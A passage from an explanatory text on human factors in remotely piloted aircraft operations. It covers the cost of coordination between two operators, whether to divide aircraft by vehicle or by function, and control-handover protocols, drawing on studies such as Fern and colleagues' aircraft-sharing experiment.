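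Coordination reduces this advantage. If talking to each other lengthens each check from 30 seconds to 40, the chance that both operators are up to date falls to 14 per cent. The pair would still do better than one person alone until each check took 66 seconds. This assumes that neither operator needs to know the modes of the other's vehicles. If their vehicles share airspace or a task, both operators may have to track some of the same modes.

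*Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) addresses this trade-off by examining how multi-vehicle operations become more complex when several operators must coordinate several remotely piloted aircraft. The study used a desktop simulation to examine task load, which depended on the number of aircraft, as well as crew size and how the crew divided the work.

How best to divide the work is an open question. In *A Multi-Method Approach To Work Design for Crew*, Marshall, Sanderson and Neal (2023) note that most safety regulators let a crew operate only one remotely piloted aircraft at a time because of workload concerns. They describe how to compare designs for larger operations by analysing the work, modelling it on a computer and then testing it with people.

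Suppose two operators share four aircraft, each with a flight mode and a camera mode. Each operator could take two aircraft, or one could fly all four while the other runs the cameras. Either way, each operator has four modes to track. The keeping-track experiments suggest that dividing the aircraft would make the modes easier to remember, because people mix up values of the same kind, and dividing by function would give each operator four modes of the same kind. Dividing by function also makes the camera operator's work depend on the flight operator's, since changing an aircraft's flight mode can spoil its camera's view. But it lets each operator specialise and learn only one set of modes.

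Giving everyone the same number of aircraft may not share the work fairly. If exceptions cause most of the workload, as the NASA working group suggested, an operator with two aircraft in bad weather could be busier than one with six in clear skies. Samantha Emerson of the research company Aptima, who leads a project on this problem for NASA, similarly told DRONELIFE (2026) that the ideal ratio of operators to aircraft depends on more than the number of aircraft, and that researchers have to consider the whole aviation system around them.

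Operators can also pass vehicles back and forth as their workload changes, as the pairs did in the experiment by Fern and colleagues. Both partners could see every aircraft's route and camera picture, but only one could control each aircraft at a time. To take over an aircraft, a partner pressed a request button, and the current controller had to approve the request. A red icon marked each aircraft the operator was not controlling.

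Pairs scored significantly higher with five aircraft than with three, 62 per cent compared with 55. Fern and colleagues took the results as support for sharing, and reported that partners moved aircraft to whoever had the most urgent task. But the experiment didn't test partners with separate aircraft or one person working alone, so it doesn't show that sharing was better than either.

Sharing aircraft means operators must also track who is controlling each one. Fern and colleagues point out that operators must also know who is responsible for each target, or even for each mission. Two operators can each believe the other has Aircraft 2, leaving nobody watching it. The approval step makes this less likely during a handover because both people have to act, but it also interrupts the current controller, who may be the busier of the two.

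The new controller also takes over a mode that someone else chose. A handover message such as "Aircraft 2, self-routing, 20 seconds to veto any new route" would give them both the mode and the time they have to reject a route.
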